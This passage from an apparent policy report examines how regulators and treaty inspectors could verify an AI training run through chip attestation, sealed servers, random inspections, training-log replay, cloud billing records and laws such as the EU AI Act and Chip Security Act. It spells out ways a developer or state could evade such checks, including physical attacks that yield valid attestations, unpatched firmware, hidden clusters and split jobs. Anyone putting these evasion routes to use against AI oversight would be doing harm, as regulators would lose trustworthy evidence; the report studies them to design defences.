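None of these devices would detect 1,000 undisclosed GPUs in another city, because the reviewer wouldn't know to install them there. The log of the approved run would reveal those GPUs only if they contributed to the approved model, because its weights would then change without a matching log entry. If they trained a separate model, the log would show nothing unusual.

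Baker and colleagues propose tracking random samples of AI chips from the factory until they are destroyed, with inspections to confirm where the chips are and who owns them. Chips sold before tracking began would be a problem, though they think inspectors could trace many of these afterwards. A lock that stopped chips from working without a licence would make a hidden data centre useless, but only if every chip in it had the lock and the owner couldn't remove it.

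They also rely on people, since a hidden data centre needs builders, suppliers and engineers, any of whom might report it. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees compare the developer's declarations with what they know of their own work, on a computer that representatives of both sides supervise without seeing the screen. Employees would visit the verifier's office regularly, so that a visit wouldn't identify anyone as a whistleblower. Such a programme needs no new hardware and could begin before any of the devices are ready. However, a developer might confine the secret to a small group of loyal staff.

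## How a signed record can be false

Chipmakers designed confidential computing to protect customers from the companies that rent them machines. According to Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, NVIDIA intended its first confidential GPU to stop whoever runs the server from reading or altering the customer's code and data.

The operator of a training run may have a reason to deceive a reviewer who is checking the run against its approved plan. In the invented run, the developer has the 2,048 servers in its own building for 90 days, and its own technicians open them for repairs. Security cameras and locked cages normally help keep a dishonest employee away from the chips, as Gloria Z notes, but in this run they belong to the developer.

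The reviewer also has less power than a cloud customer. A customer can keep its data encrypted until attestation passes, and in NVIDIA's design for deploying AI models, an attestation service checks the hardware before releasing the decryption keys. The developer under review already has the data, code and weights, so the reviewer has nothing to withhold if attestation fails.

NVIDIA doesn't try to stop an operator from cutting off a virtual machine's power or network. A customer would notice the outage and could move to another provider, but the reviewer would only see that a report was missing and couldn't tell whether the developer had caused the outage on purpose.

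### What has to be true before a signature means anything

The reviewer can verify the mathematics of a signature in a fraction of a second. Whether to believe the signed report depends on five conditions that the mathematics doesn't cover:

| Condition | Who vouches for it | What the reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| The signing key stayed secret | The maker for the time in the factory, the operator for the time in the data centre | Almost nothing directly |
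| The maker certified only genuine chips | The maker | Whether the certificate is valid, and whether the maker's shipping records include the chip |
| The firmware had no known flaw | The maker, with help from outside researchers | The version in the report against the latest security notices |
| The report was fresh | The reviewer, who issued the nonce | Its own list of nonces |
| The report came from the chip in the approved server | The operator, unless someone visits | The identity in the report against the card in the rack |

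In the first and last rows the reviewer depends partly on the developer, whose honesty is in question.

The first two conditions are about who controls the keys. Gloria Z writes that anyone who has a chip's key, or who can certify a new one, can in principle produce valid reports with any measurements they like, without having the chip. Nertney says NVIDIA destroys its copies of the private key in each H100's fuses during manufacture, but outsiders have to take that on trust. An auditor could watch the process in the factory, but as Gloria Z notes, everyone else would then have to trust the auditor.

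False certificates would be slightly easier to catch. The reviewer could ask NVIDIA for a list of the GPUs it shipped to the developer and look for identities in the reports that aren't on the list. This would expose a certificate made with a stolen signing key, but not one that NVIDIA had issued dishonestly, since NVIDIA could also alter the list.

The reviewer can ensure freshness almost entirely by itself. NVIDIA's verification service checks for repeated nonces, but according to Nertney it stores each one for only 24 hours, and separate copies of the service don't share their lists. The reviewer should therefore keep its own list and accept each nonce only once. It should also check for revoked certificates online, because Nertney warns that an offline verifier may have an outdated revocation list.

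### Physical access to the server

In October 2025, as SecurityWeek reported, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that an operator with physical access could obtain valid attestations for GPU work done outside the protected environment. If a university group could do this, the reviewer should assume that a large AI developer's engineers could too. A valid report from a server in the developer's own building does not prove that the work ran in the protected environment.

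The manufacturers answered that such attacks fall outside their threat model, the set of attacks they undertake to withstand. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), published on 28 October, repeated the company's earlier position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD has the same position, and SC Media reported that neither company intended to issue a fix. This position is defensible for cloud customers, because big cloud companies guard their buildings and have little reason to attack their own servers.

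Intel and NVIDIA promise some physical protection, but its limits are vague. Kodalapura, writing for Intel, lists protection against "simple" physical attacks among the objectives of TDX, and NVIDIA's paper on the H100 puts "basic" ones in scope and "sophisticated" ones out of scope. Neither term specifies how much skill or money an attacker would need. NVIDIA's marketing page *Confidential AI Solutions* promises attested protection "regardless of where the platform or workload is running". That is hard to reconcile with Intel's advice about earlier physical attacks, that anyone relying on a machine should know how well its owner protects it physically.

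In the same notice, Intel suggested that owners could prove which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold for those machines. A cloud company could use this to show that a server is in one of its guarded data centres. If the developer owns the servers, the same proof would only confirm that the developer has access to them. A run on rented chips may therefore give better evidence than a run on the developer's own chips, provided the cloud company has no stake in the result.

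AMD has since been somewhat more flexible about physical attacks. Academic researchers reported another flaw in its server processors, exploitable only with physical access. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes this flaw as also outside the threat model, but the company released fixes dated 2 December 2025 as an extra layer of defence. The notice gives a "platform info bit" for the fix, which presumably lets a verifier see from the attestation report whether a server has it. AMD only recommends the update, but a reviewer could insist on that bit.

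Makers respond more regularly to flaws that an operator can exploit through software. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes one that an administrator could use to undermine a protected virtual machine. AMD gave it a public vulnerability number and a severity score of 5.9 out of 10, and scheduled fixes. The difference matters to a reviewer because makers' verification services check whether a machine has the required updates. If the maker issues no update for a physical attack, a vulnerable machine will keep passing the check.

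### Firmware with a known flaw

Even after a maker issues a fix, its verification service may accept the old version for a long time. According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, Intel published a set of TDX fixes on 10 February 2026, together with the reference data that a verifier needs to tell fixed machines from unfixed ones. But a verifier gets the new data only if it requests the "early" version. The default "standard" version won't include these fixes until 10 February 2027. Intel keeps this 12-month gap as a policy, to give customers more choice.

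Suppose the invented run lasted from 1 March to 29 May 2026. A reviewer using the default setting would have accepted servers that lacked the February fixes. The servers could also have lacked the August 2025 fixes, which the default setting didn't enforce until 12 August 2026.

Google reviewed Intel's TDX module in 2025 and found vulnerabilities in the latest release. Intel told Google that it had fixed all of them in versions 1.5.24, 1.5.25 and 2.0.14, depending on the processor. The February list requires those versions.

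Asking for the early data is no extra work for the reviewer, but it is for the developer. Some servers can load a new TDX module while they run, and others have to restart. Certain other fixes need new start-up firmware from the server's manufacturer, which the developer may have to wait for. The invented run already includes one restart a day, so the developer could install most updates during a pause. The approved plan could allow a fixed number of days for this, after which the reviewer would reject reports from any server that hadn't updated.

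Gloria Z argues that once a maker has patched a flaw, verifiers should immediately treat machines on the old version as insecure. If Intel announced a flaw on day 60, that rule would cover reports from day 61 on, but the reviewer would still have 60 days of reports from flawed firmware. The developer might have known about the flaw earlier, and new signatures can't make those reports reliable. The best remedy is evidence the reviewer can recheck, such as a log of training steps with saved weights, which lets it rerun a sample of the steps on other machines.

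A server can also fail attestation because of its age. Intel stops looking for vulnerabilities in a processor when its servicing period ends. After the next round of fixes, according to Intel, the processor no longer gets a positive attestation result, even if nobody has found a flaw in it. The reviewer should check when servicing ends for each processor model before approving a plan.

### Seals and inspections

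A tamper-evident enclosure shows damage if someone opens it, and a tamper-responsive one destroys the chip's keys or disables the chip before the intruder can use it. Petrie and Aarne match the two types to different opponents. An opponent who wants to cheat unnoticed has to avoid leaving a broken seal, so tamper evidence is enough to check what a developer has already done. An opponent who intends to break an agreement openly won't be deterred by a seal, so a promise about future use needs a tamper-responsive enclosure.

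A seal should be enough for an approved training run that has finished. The main difficulty is maintenance, because one server fails every day in the hypothetical run and technicians would break 90 seals to make legitimate repairs. An inspector could reseal each server after its repair, or the developer could leave broken servers sealed and swap in sealed spares. Using spares would take less of the inspectors' time and would also stop the developer from declaring a healthy server broken and putting it to other work unnoticed.

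Tamper-responsive enclosures could destroy GPUs by mistake. If one enclosure in a thousand triggered falsely during the run, about 16 GPUs would be lost, worth roughly $490,000 at $30,000 each. The enclosures would also need more cooperation from the GPU maker, which may not be willing. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues against any built-in control that could disable a GPU remotely. A tamper response would let a chip disable itself, though not necessarily by remote control.

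Banks already keep keys in small tamper-responsive devices called hardware security modules. A server with eight GPUs is much larger and hotter, and its enclosure must let cooling through while keeping tools out. Baker and colleagues list designing and manufacturing suitable server enclosures as an open problem. Petrie and Aarne also leave this to future work and warn that anything fitted after manufacture needs extra protection on its way to the customer.

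Nobody has published a firm price, but Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate an increase of 1–2% for the whole system, including the guarantee processor, in normal circumstances, 5% if regulation required it, and 20% with strong support from the top. The invented run's GPUs would cost about $490 million at the same price, so a 5% increase would add about $25 million, or $1,500 per GPU.

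Seals are useful only if someone inspects them. Each server has its own keys, so if the reviewer accepts each identity only once, a developer would in principle need to tamper with about as many servers as it wanted to falsify reports for. If the developer tampered with 1% of the 2,048 servers, inspectors would have to examine about 220, chosen at random, for a 90% chance of finding at least one that had been tampered with. If it tampered with 10%, they would have to examine about 22. At Shavit's rate of 1,000 GPUs per inspector per year, one inspector would need about 21 months for the larger sample and about nine weeks for the smaller one.

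Those numbers are valid only if tampering leaves a mark. Technicians open ordinary servers all the time, so an inspector who found an unsealed case with a few scratches would learn nothing about whether someone had tampered with it. Inspections without seals could start immediately but would mostly confirm serial numbers.

### Open designs

Someone who never opens the server could still exploit a flaw in the chip's design or a back door that the maker put there. Outsiders can't rule out either for NVIDIA's GPUs, because most of the confidential computing system is closed. Gu and colleagues could only speculate about how parts of it work.

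Several projects publish the complete design of a root of trust. OpenTitan is a design for a separate security chip, and Caliptra is a design for a block that a maker can build into a larger chip. Gloria Z mentions both, along with the company Tropic Square, and says some open designs are already in commercial products such as Chromebooks. She expects makers to share more of this work, because security components used by parties who distrust each other tend to become public goods.

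Anyone can check an open design for mistakes and back doors, but this doesn't show that the factory followed the design. Baker and colleagues list a reliable way to check a scanned chip against its published design as an open research problem. They also want open designs for secure boot and confidential computing in the leading AI chips. The designs are free, but using them would require new chips, so Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years for new hardware to displace the old would probably apply.

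Openness doesn't solve key custody either, because an open chip still needs a secret key and someone to certify it. One option is a physically unclonable function, a circuit that derives its key from tiny accidental differences between chips. The factory would not have to write the private key into the chip, which removes one opportunity to copy it. The maker would still have to certify the matching public key, and a dishonest maker could certify one that belonged to no chip.

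### More than one signer

A second company's signature often adds less assurance than it seems to. For example, when Intel's Trust Authority forwards GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service, it copies NVIDIA's answer into its own signed result, so the reviewer still relies on NVIDIA's assessment of the GPU.

The risk of error also depends on whether the signers vouch for the same fact. Suppose two makers each supply evidence that has a 1% chance of being false, independently of the other's. If one vouches for the processor and the other for the GPU, and the reviewer needs both to be right, the chance that at least one is false is about 2%. If both vouch for the same fact, such as the total amount of compute, and the reviewer accepts it only when they agree, the chance that both are false is 0.01%.

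Today's chips mostly provide the first kind of combination. The second kind usually needs evidence from outside the chip. The reviewer could compare the log of training steps with readings from the reviewer's own electricity meter or samples of the network traffic, and could interview the staff. Baker and colleagues recommend this kind of redundancy, with six largely independent layers, only one of which is the chips' own security features. However, separate devices cost money and have their own flaws.

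### A firm and a state

The number of these defences a reviewer needs depends on who might be cheating. Gloria Z contrasts a commercial operator that wants to cut corners with a state that may have had access to the data centre in advance, has influence over chipmakers, and can call on large intelligence services.

| Assumption | A large firm that fears penalties | A state |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tampered with the servers | Matters, because the firm may own the building | Matters |
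| The firmware was up to date | Matters, because known flaws are public | Matters |
| Reports were fresh and came from the right chips | Matters, but the reviewer controls most of it | Matters |
| The maker guarded its keys and certified honestly | Matters little, unless the firm makes its own chips | Matters |
| The chip has no deliberate back door | Matters little, with the same exception | Matters |
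| The factory built the published design | Hardly matters | Matters |

A firm would need to steal or buy access to the maker's key system to defeat the fourth assumption. Tampering with its own servers is more feasible, but would involve several engineers, any of whom might talk, and would be hard to explain afterwards as a mistake. A firm that wanted to cheat would more likely leave a setting out of the measured software, or do the forbidden work where no signed record is made. Up-to-date firmware, the reviewer's own nonces, seals and a modest number of unannounced inspections would probably be enough against such a firm, although the seals still have to be developed.

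A state could attack the supply chain. Gloria Z thinks a treaty probably couldn't rely only on chipmakers based in one country, since a government might put pressure on them or plant a flaw with their help. Open designs, scans of finished chips and keys from several countries are worthwhile mainly in this case. Baker and colleagues judge the methods by whether they would work against states determined to hide violations. They think such states will probably be able to circumvent both the chips' security features and the separate monitoring devices until research has made substantial progress.

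## Use in a domestic conformity check

A national regulator has powers over a firm that don't depend on the state of its chips. If the law allows, it can subpoena emails and cloud bills, enter the building, and prosecute a manager who signs a false statement. A treaty inspector has much less power. Ansari points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency works with the consent of the states it inspects, and that a similar body for AI would face the same limit.

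These powers help with completeness, where the signed records are weakest. NVIDIA's GPUs don't sign a statement that nothing else ran on them, but a company officer can sign one and risk prosecution if it is false. A false statement is easier to produce than a false chip record, but the officer's statement would at least cover GPUs that appear in no record, such as 1,000 GPUs in another city.

### Who would cheat at home

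Petrie and Aarne treat developers under domestic oversight as covert adversaries, who might break a rule if they expected to go unnoticed. They would involve only a few trusted employees, for fear of whistleblowers. The developers might use a firmware flaw that they could later call an accident, tamper with a few selected devices, exploit a vaguely worded rule, or quietly change how a cluster is connected.

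Random inspections limit the developer to tampering that inspectors would miss, or to tampering with a few machines that it could plausibly report as lost. If the developer had altered 20 of the 2,048 servers in the invented run and inspectors chose 220 at random, they would pick about two of the altered ones on average. Inspectors might accept the loss of two servers as bad luck, so the approved plan should count any server that the developer can't produce as a failed inspection. The regulator can also subpoena the purchase, repair and disposal records.

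Petrie and Aarne cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as an example of large-scale corporate deception. Dozens of employees worked on changes that let cars pass tests they should have failed, which is more people than one might expect to take part when a whistleblower programme exists. Measurements on the road, outside the official test, eventually exposed the deception. A regulator checking a training run similarly needs a measurement that the developer neither takes nor schedules.

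If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider can supply usage records. According to Ansari, providers already record the type of chip, chip-hours used, network layout, power draw and bandwidth for billing and fraud detection. The bill for the invented run should show about 35.4 million GPU-hours, and it would also show a second large job on the same account.

Such records cover only one provider's business and exclude chips that the developer owns. A developer could also split a job between providers. Ansari cites a calculation that training BLOOM, a language model, took 5.8 × 10²³ operations and could have looked like 58 jobs of 10²² each. Providers would struggle to spot this without sharing information, but a regulator could demand the same customer's records from all of them. Providers can also run classifiers that detect training from power and network use. These reached 95%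 accuracy on ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested them against customers trying to evade detection.

### The invented run, from approval to final report

Suppose the developer rents Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode from a cloud company that has no stake in the model. The check could have five stages:

| Stage | What the regulator receives | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Hashes of the virtual machine image, configuration and data; a list of chips and spares; a signed declaration | Available now |
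| Attestation at launch | 18,432 signed reports | Available now for chips, firmware and images; one statement covering the whole job needs engineering |
| Log commitments | One hash a day | Sending them is available now; a trustworthy log needs engineering; a log independent of the developer's software needs new firmware or hardware |
| Sampled replay | Results of repeated training steps | Needs engineering |
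| Final report | Totals, exceptions, the hash of the final weights and a second declaration | Available now |

The developer registers the hashes before training, and an officer declares that the list of clusters is complete. The regulator or an auditor reads the source code and watches the build if outsiders can't reproduce the image. Registration needs legal authority and staff more than technology.

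The plan also has to cover interruptions to training. Petrie and Aarne report that Meta's training of Llama 3 on about 16,000 H100s had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and that hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected ones. At that rate the hypothetical run would stop about 777 times in 90 days, or nearly nine times a day, although most stops wouldn't require a new server. If every restart needed a regulator's permission, the run would probably never finish, so the plan should list the kinds of restart the developer may carry out and report afterwards.

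At launch, the regulator issues its nonces and checks the attestation reports against the plan. The cloud company confirms which racks the developer has rented, and an inspector can visit a sample of them to compare the cards with the identities in the reports. The developer's technicians have no access to the building, which matters because physical access is enough to produce false reports. A developer that owns its servers would need seals or more frequent inspections to provide equally good evidence.

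**Log commitments.** Ninety daily hashes take up 2,880 bytes, so the regulator could store them in a spreadsheet. The difficult part is the software that writes the log, which nobody has yet shown to work across thousands of servers. The daily hash is more useful if the regulator also checks the log's step count against the cloud company's usage figures. If the company billed a full day on every GPU but the log advanced by 8,000 steps instead of 8,640, about an hour and 47 minutes of GPU time is unaccounted for. The law can also require the developer to keep the log, the data and the saved weights, and make it an offence to destroy them.

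**Sampled replay.** Repeating a step takes the least compute straight away, while the servers still hold the weights. Replaying it weeks later takes far more, because the cluster has to restart from the last save before that step and work forward. If the developer saved the weights once an hour, reaching a randomly chosen step that originally took ten seconds would take 30 minutes on average. Regulators should reserve late replays for days when something else looks wrong.

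When a replay fails, the regulator can ask for the server's error logs, repeat the step on other machines and interview the engineers, whereas a treaty inspector may have only the mismatch and a denial. The replays can run on the attested servers, so the training data don't have to leave them.

For the final report, the developer submits the last hash of the log, the hash of the final weights, the step and operation totals, and a list of every exception. The regulator should record what kind of evidence supports each finding. The chips' signatures support the finding on firmware, and hashes computed by measured software support the findings on the program and data. The step count depends on the log and the replays. The finding that nothing else ran depends mostly on the cloud company's records and the officer's declaration, so a report that marked all these findings as verified in the same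 way would mislead readers.

### Testing the readiness marks

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy sorts 20 hardware mechanisms into four groups. "Currently deployable" means that functional prototypes or production systems exist, "near-term" that only engineering remains, "requires R&D" that the idea is plausible but lacks a working prototype, and "speculative" that it has no clear route to one. He also rates how well each mechanism suits a domestic regulator and a treaty body:

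| Mechanism | Readiness | Domestic regulation | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider records | Currently deployable | Strong fit | Limited |
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable | Applicable with caveats | Strong fit |
| Workload attestation in a TEE | Requires R&D | Strong fit | Applicable with caveats |
| Proof of training, including replay | Requires R&D | Applicable with caveats | Strong fit |
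| Operation count on the chip | Requires R&D | Applicable with caveats | Strong fit |
| Guarantee processor | Requires R&D | Applicable with caveats | Strong fit |

The first two rows support the marks for registration and the final report. The inspection rating seems low for a regulator with a legal right of entry, though Ansari's objection that inspections take a lot of labour and can't be continuous also applies domestically.

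He rates workload attestation inconsistently, putting it in the "requires R&D" group but including it among deployable or near-term mechanisms when he discusses domestic regulation. The lower rating depends partly on the old one-GPU limit, which eight-GPU Blackwell servers have since surpassed. He also rates remote attestation as near-term where it builds on commercial TEEs, and reserves "requires R&D" for versions that could resist a state that physically possesses the chips. The mark "available now" for attesting firmware and images therefore seems fair for a firm that rents its servers.

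The "needs engineering" mark is harder to defend for replay. Liu and Sharma have a working prototype, so Ansari's definition of "requires R&D" no longer fits replay on one or two GPUs. It still fits replay on a cluster of 16,384, because nobody has settled what happens when some servers in a distributed job are dishonest. The mark is also optimistic for the log, and a regulator planning a check for 2027 should assume that neither replay nor the log will be ready at full scale.

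Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop chips that report operation counts, and that these chips would take another four years to spread widely. Adapting the performance counters already in GPUs would be quicker. He recommends this for domestic use with cooperative providers, but calls it the weakest design against cheating, because chipmakers built the counters for debugging and exposed them through firmware.

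The domestic and treaty columns are nearly opposite. A firm's own regulator can use evidence from a cloud company, but Petrie and Aarne doubt that rival states would all trust any one company to see so much of their AI programmes. A treaty body therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on a trusted intermediary, and the mechanisms that could provide it are the least developed.

### Whether any rule asks for hardware evidence

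Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on developers' self-reported compute figures, and that none had an independent technical way to verify them.

The EU AI Act comes closest to a setting where such evidence would matter. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and the developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The hypothetical run would cross that threshold on about day 18. The Act also requires developers to document the computing resources and training time they used, which they can do by recording their own figures. Articles 91 and 92 let the European Commission demand documents and evaluate a model, including by accessing its source code, and the Commission can fine a company for supplying misleading information. The power to evaluate covers the model, so using it to demand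 signed reports from the chips that trained the model would require a broad reading of the Act.

US state lawmakers have concentrated on disclosure and audits. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers developers' safety plans and incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. In California, SB 813 as introduced in 2025 would have let approved independent bodies certify AI developers, and AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with the state. An auditor under such a law could accept attestation reports, but a duty to undergo an audit doesn't oblige a developer to produce them. A hardware requirement would more likely come from the standards that auditors adopt.

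The same is true of the accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. If Congress passed the new version, auditors would need to know what had run on a company's chips and how much of it people had directed, but current attestation can't show the latter.

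Ansari advises lawmakers not to write rules around mechanisms that still require R&D, because nobody could enforce them and the regulator would lose credibility. By that reasoning, there should be no legal duty to submit a full signed training log in 2027, but the regulator could still ask for the firmware and image reports that chips can already sign.

### Location checks as a precedent

The nearest thing to a hardware evidence rule is NVIDIA's requirement of 30 November 2026, which concerns where chips are. It requires some overseas cloud providers to run Fleet Intelligence, which will supply evidence for audits by the US Commerce Department. According to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026), the rule applies to "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out computing for AI. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as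 Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the service already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is about six times the number in the invented run.

Udinmwen notes that NVIDIA disclosed no enforcement procedure and no penalty for providers that refuse. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that NVIDIA gave no start date and didn't explain how auditors would verify a location.

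Congress may soon put a duty of this kind into law. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. Eastland reported that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval the bill needed to join the annual defence package. Congress has passed that package every year for more than half a century, but it had not yet passed this one.

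The June 2026 text published by the House Rules Committee (2026) gives the department one year from enactment to require a mechanism that reliably shows whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern". The department could choose company attestations, inspections, or signals that show roughly where a chip is. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post whose author claims no legal experience, compares a March version with the original bill of May 2025, which allowed only 180 days. In the March version, stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment. Rehman also objects that the text calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections, which gives owners time to move chips before the inspectors arrive. Predictable inspections would also ruin a check on a training run.

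The cost appears small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates about $12 million in federal spending from 2026 to 2031. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an estimate of 100 to 500 servers for timing the chips' replies, at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Ansari cites a much lower estimate of under $1 million over several years, but even the higher figure is very small compared with the price of the chips.

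In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, later said that NVIDIA representatives had told him privately "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA hasn't confirmed this or put it in writing. A regulator who wants a signed daily operation count should still ask NVIDIA's engineers directly before accepting a trade association's view that it can't be done.

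Several parts of this arrangement would suit workload records:

- The maker can make reporting a condition of supply, without new hardware.
- A law can state what the evidence must show and leave the method to an agency, which can tighten it as the technology improves.
- The March text of the Chip Security Act would require reports to the Commerce Department when a mechanism fails or when someone appears to have tampered with it. A rule on training logs could copy that almost word for word.

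The Chip Security Act applies to chips that leave the United States, and NVIDIA's requirement applies to cloud companies outside it, so neither gives an American regulator information about a cluster in Texas. A European regulator could benefit sooner, if a developer rented from a neocloud in Europe and the provider agreed to share its reports.

An outsider can check a claim about a chip's location by timing its replies, but no similar physical limit constrains a false claim about a program. A location is also a small piece of private information that rarely changes, while a training run has 777,600 steps, each based on data and code that the developer wants to keep private. An approximate location is enough to show that a chip isn't in China, but an approximate answer about which dataset a model was trained on may be worthless.

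The Commerce Department's export controls already depend on more than a chip's location. Since 19 November 2026, it has required a licence for advanced chips going to data centres that supply more than a set amount of remote computing to companies based in China and certain other countries, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Cloud companies and their suppliers therefore need to know who is using the chips and how much. This information is closer to a workload record than a chip's location is, but it doesn't include which programs the chips run.

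### Against an ordinary audit

Instead of using signed records, a regulator could send auditors to read the code, internal logs and cloud bills, and to interview staff. These audits would uncover a good deal at a firm that fears penalties, although Baker and colleagues note that the value of interviews depends on how well accomplices can lie.

The main cost of doing more is running in confidential mode. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the hypothetical run costs about $71 million, and a slowdown of 10 to 13% adds $7 million to $9 million, before any cost from slower traffic between servers. That would pay for 23 to 31 auditors for a year at $300,000 each. If the check only has to establish whether the developer stayed under a compute limit, the auditors are probably the better purchase.

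Signed records are more useful when the question is which program or data ran. An auditor who reads the training program in January has no direct way to know whether the same program was still running in March. The developer's internal logs would show this, but the developer wrote them. With attestation, the auditor can read the program carefully once and then check that it stayed the same for the whole run. Cheating would also take more people, because it would require defeating the servers' protection as well as editing the files.

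Attestation may threaten trade secrets less than chipmakers and developers sometimes suggest, because an attestation report contains hashes and version numbers, which reveal much less than the documents an ordinary auditor reads. Someone still has to read the code once to establish what the hash represents, but that could be an accredited auditor under a duty of confidentiality, and the regulator would never need a copy. Replay is more intrusive, because a failed step can lead to questions about particular data.

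The fixed costs would burden small developers most. If preparing the image, the log and the registration takes five engineers six months, it would cost $750,000 at the same salary, or about 1% of the cost of the invented run. Petrie and Aarne say DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 GPUs over 56 days. At $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $5.5 million, and the same preparation would add almost 14%. At the invented run's speed per GPU, V3's training amounts to about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so a check tied to the EU's threshold would not cover it.

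A threshold protects small firms but gives large ones a way around the check. Ansari cites a loophole in which a developer trains a large model, never releases it, and uses its output to train a smaller one that stays under the threshold. An auditor could ask where the smaller model's training data came from, but the signed log of that run would show only that the data matched their registered hash.

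Under a lighter arrangement, every developer above the threshold could file hashes of its code and data, send a daily hash of its log, let its cloud provider release the usage records, and have an officer sign the result. Developers using Blackwell chips could add signed firmware reports without turning on confidential mode. The regulator would reserve confidential mode, replay and inspections for runs where the plan restricts the data or the simpler records are inconsistent. It would have to announce that possibility before training starts, because a developer can't attest a run that has already finished.
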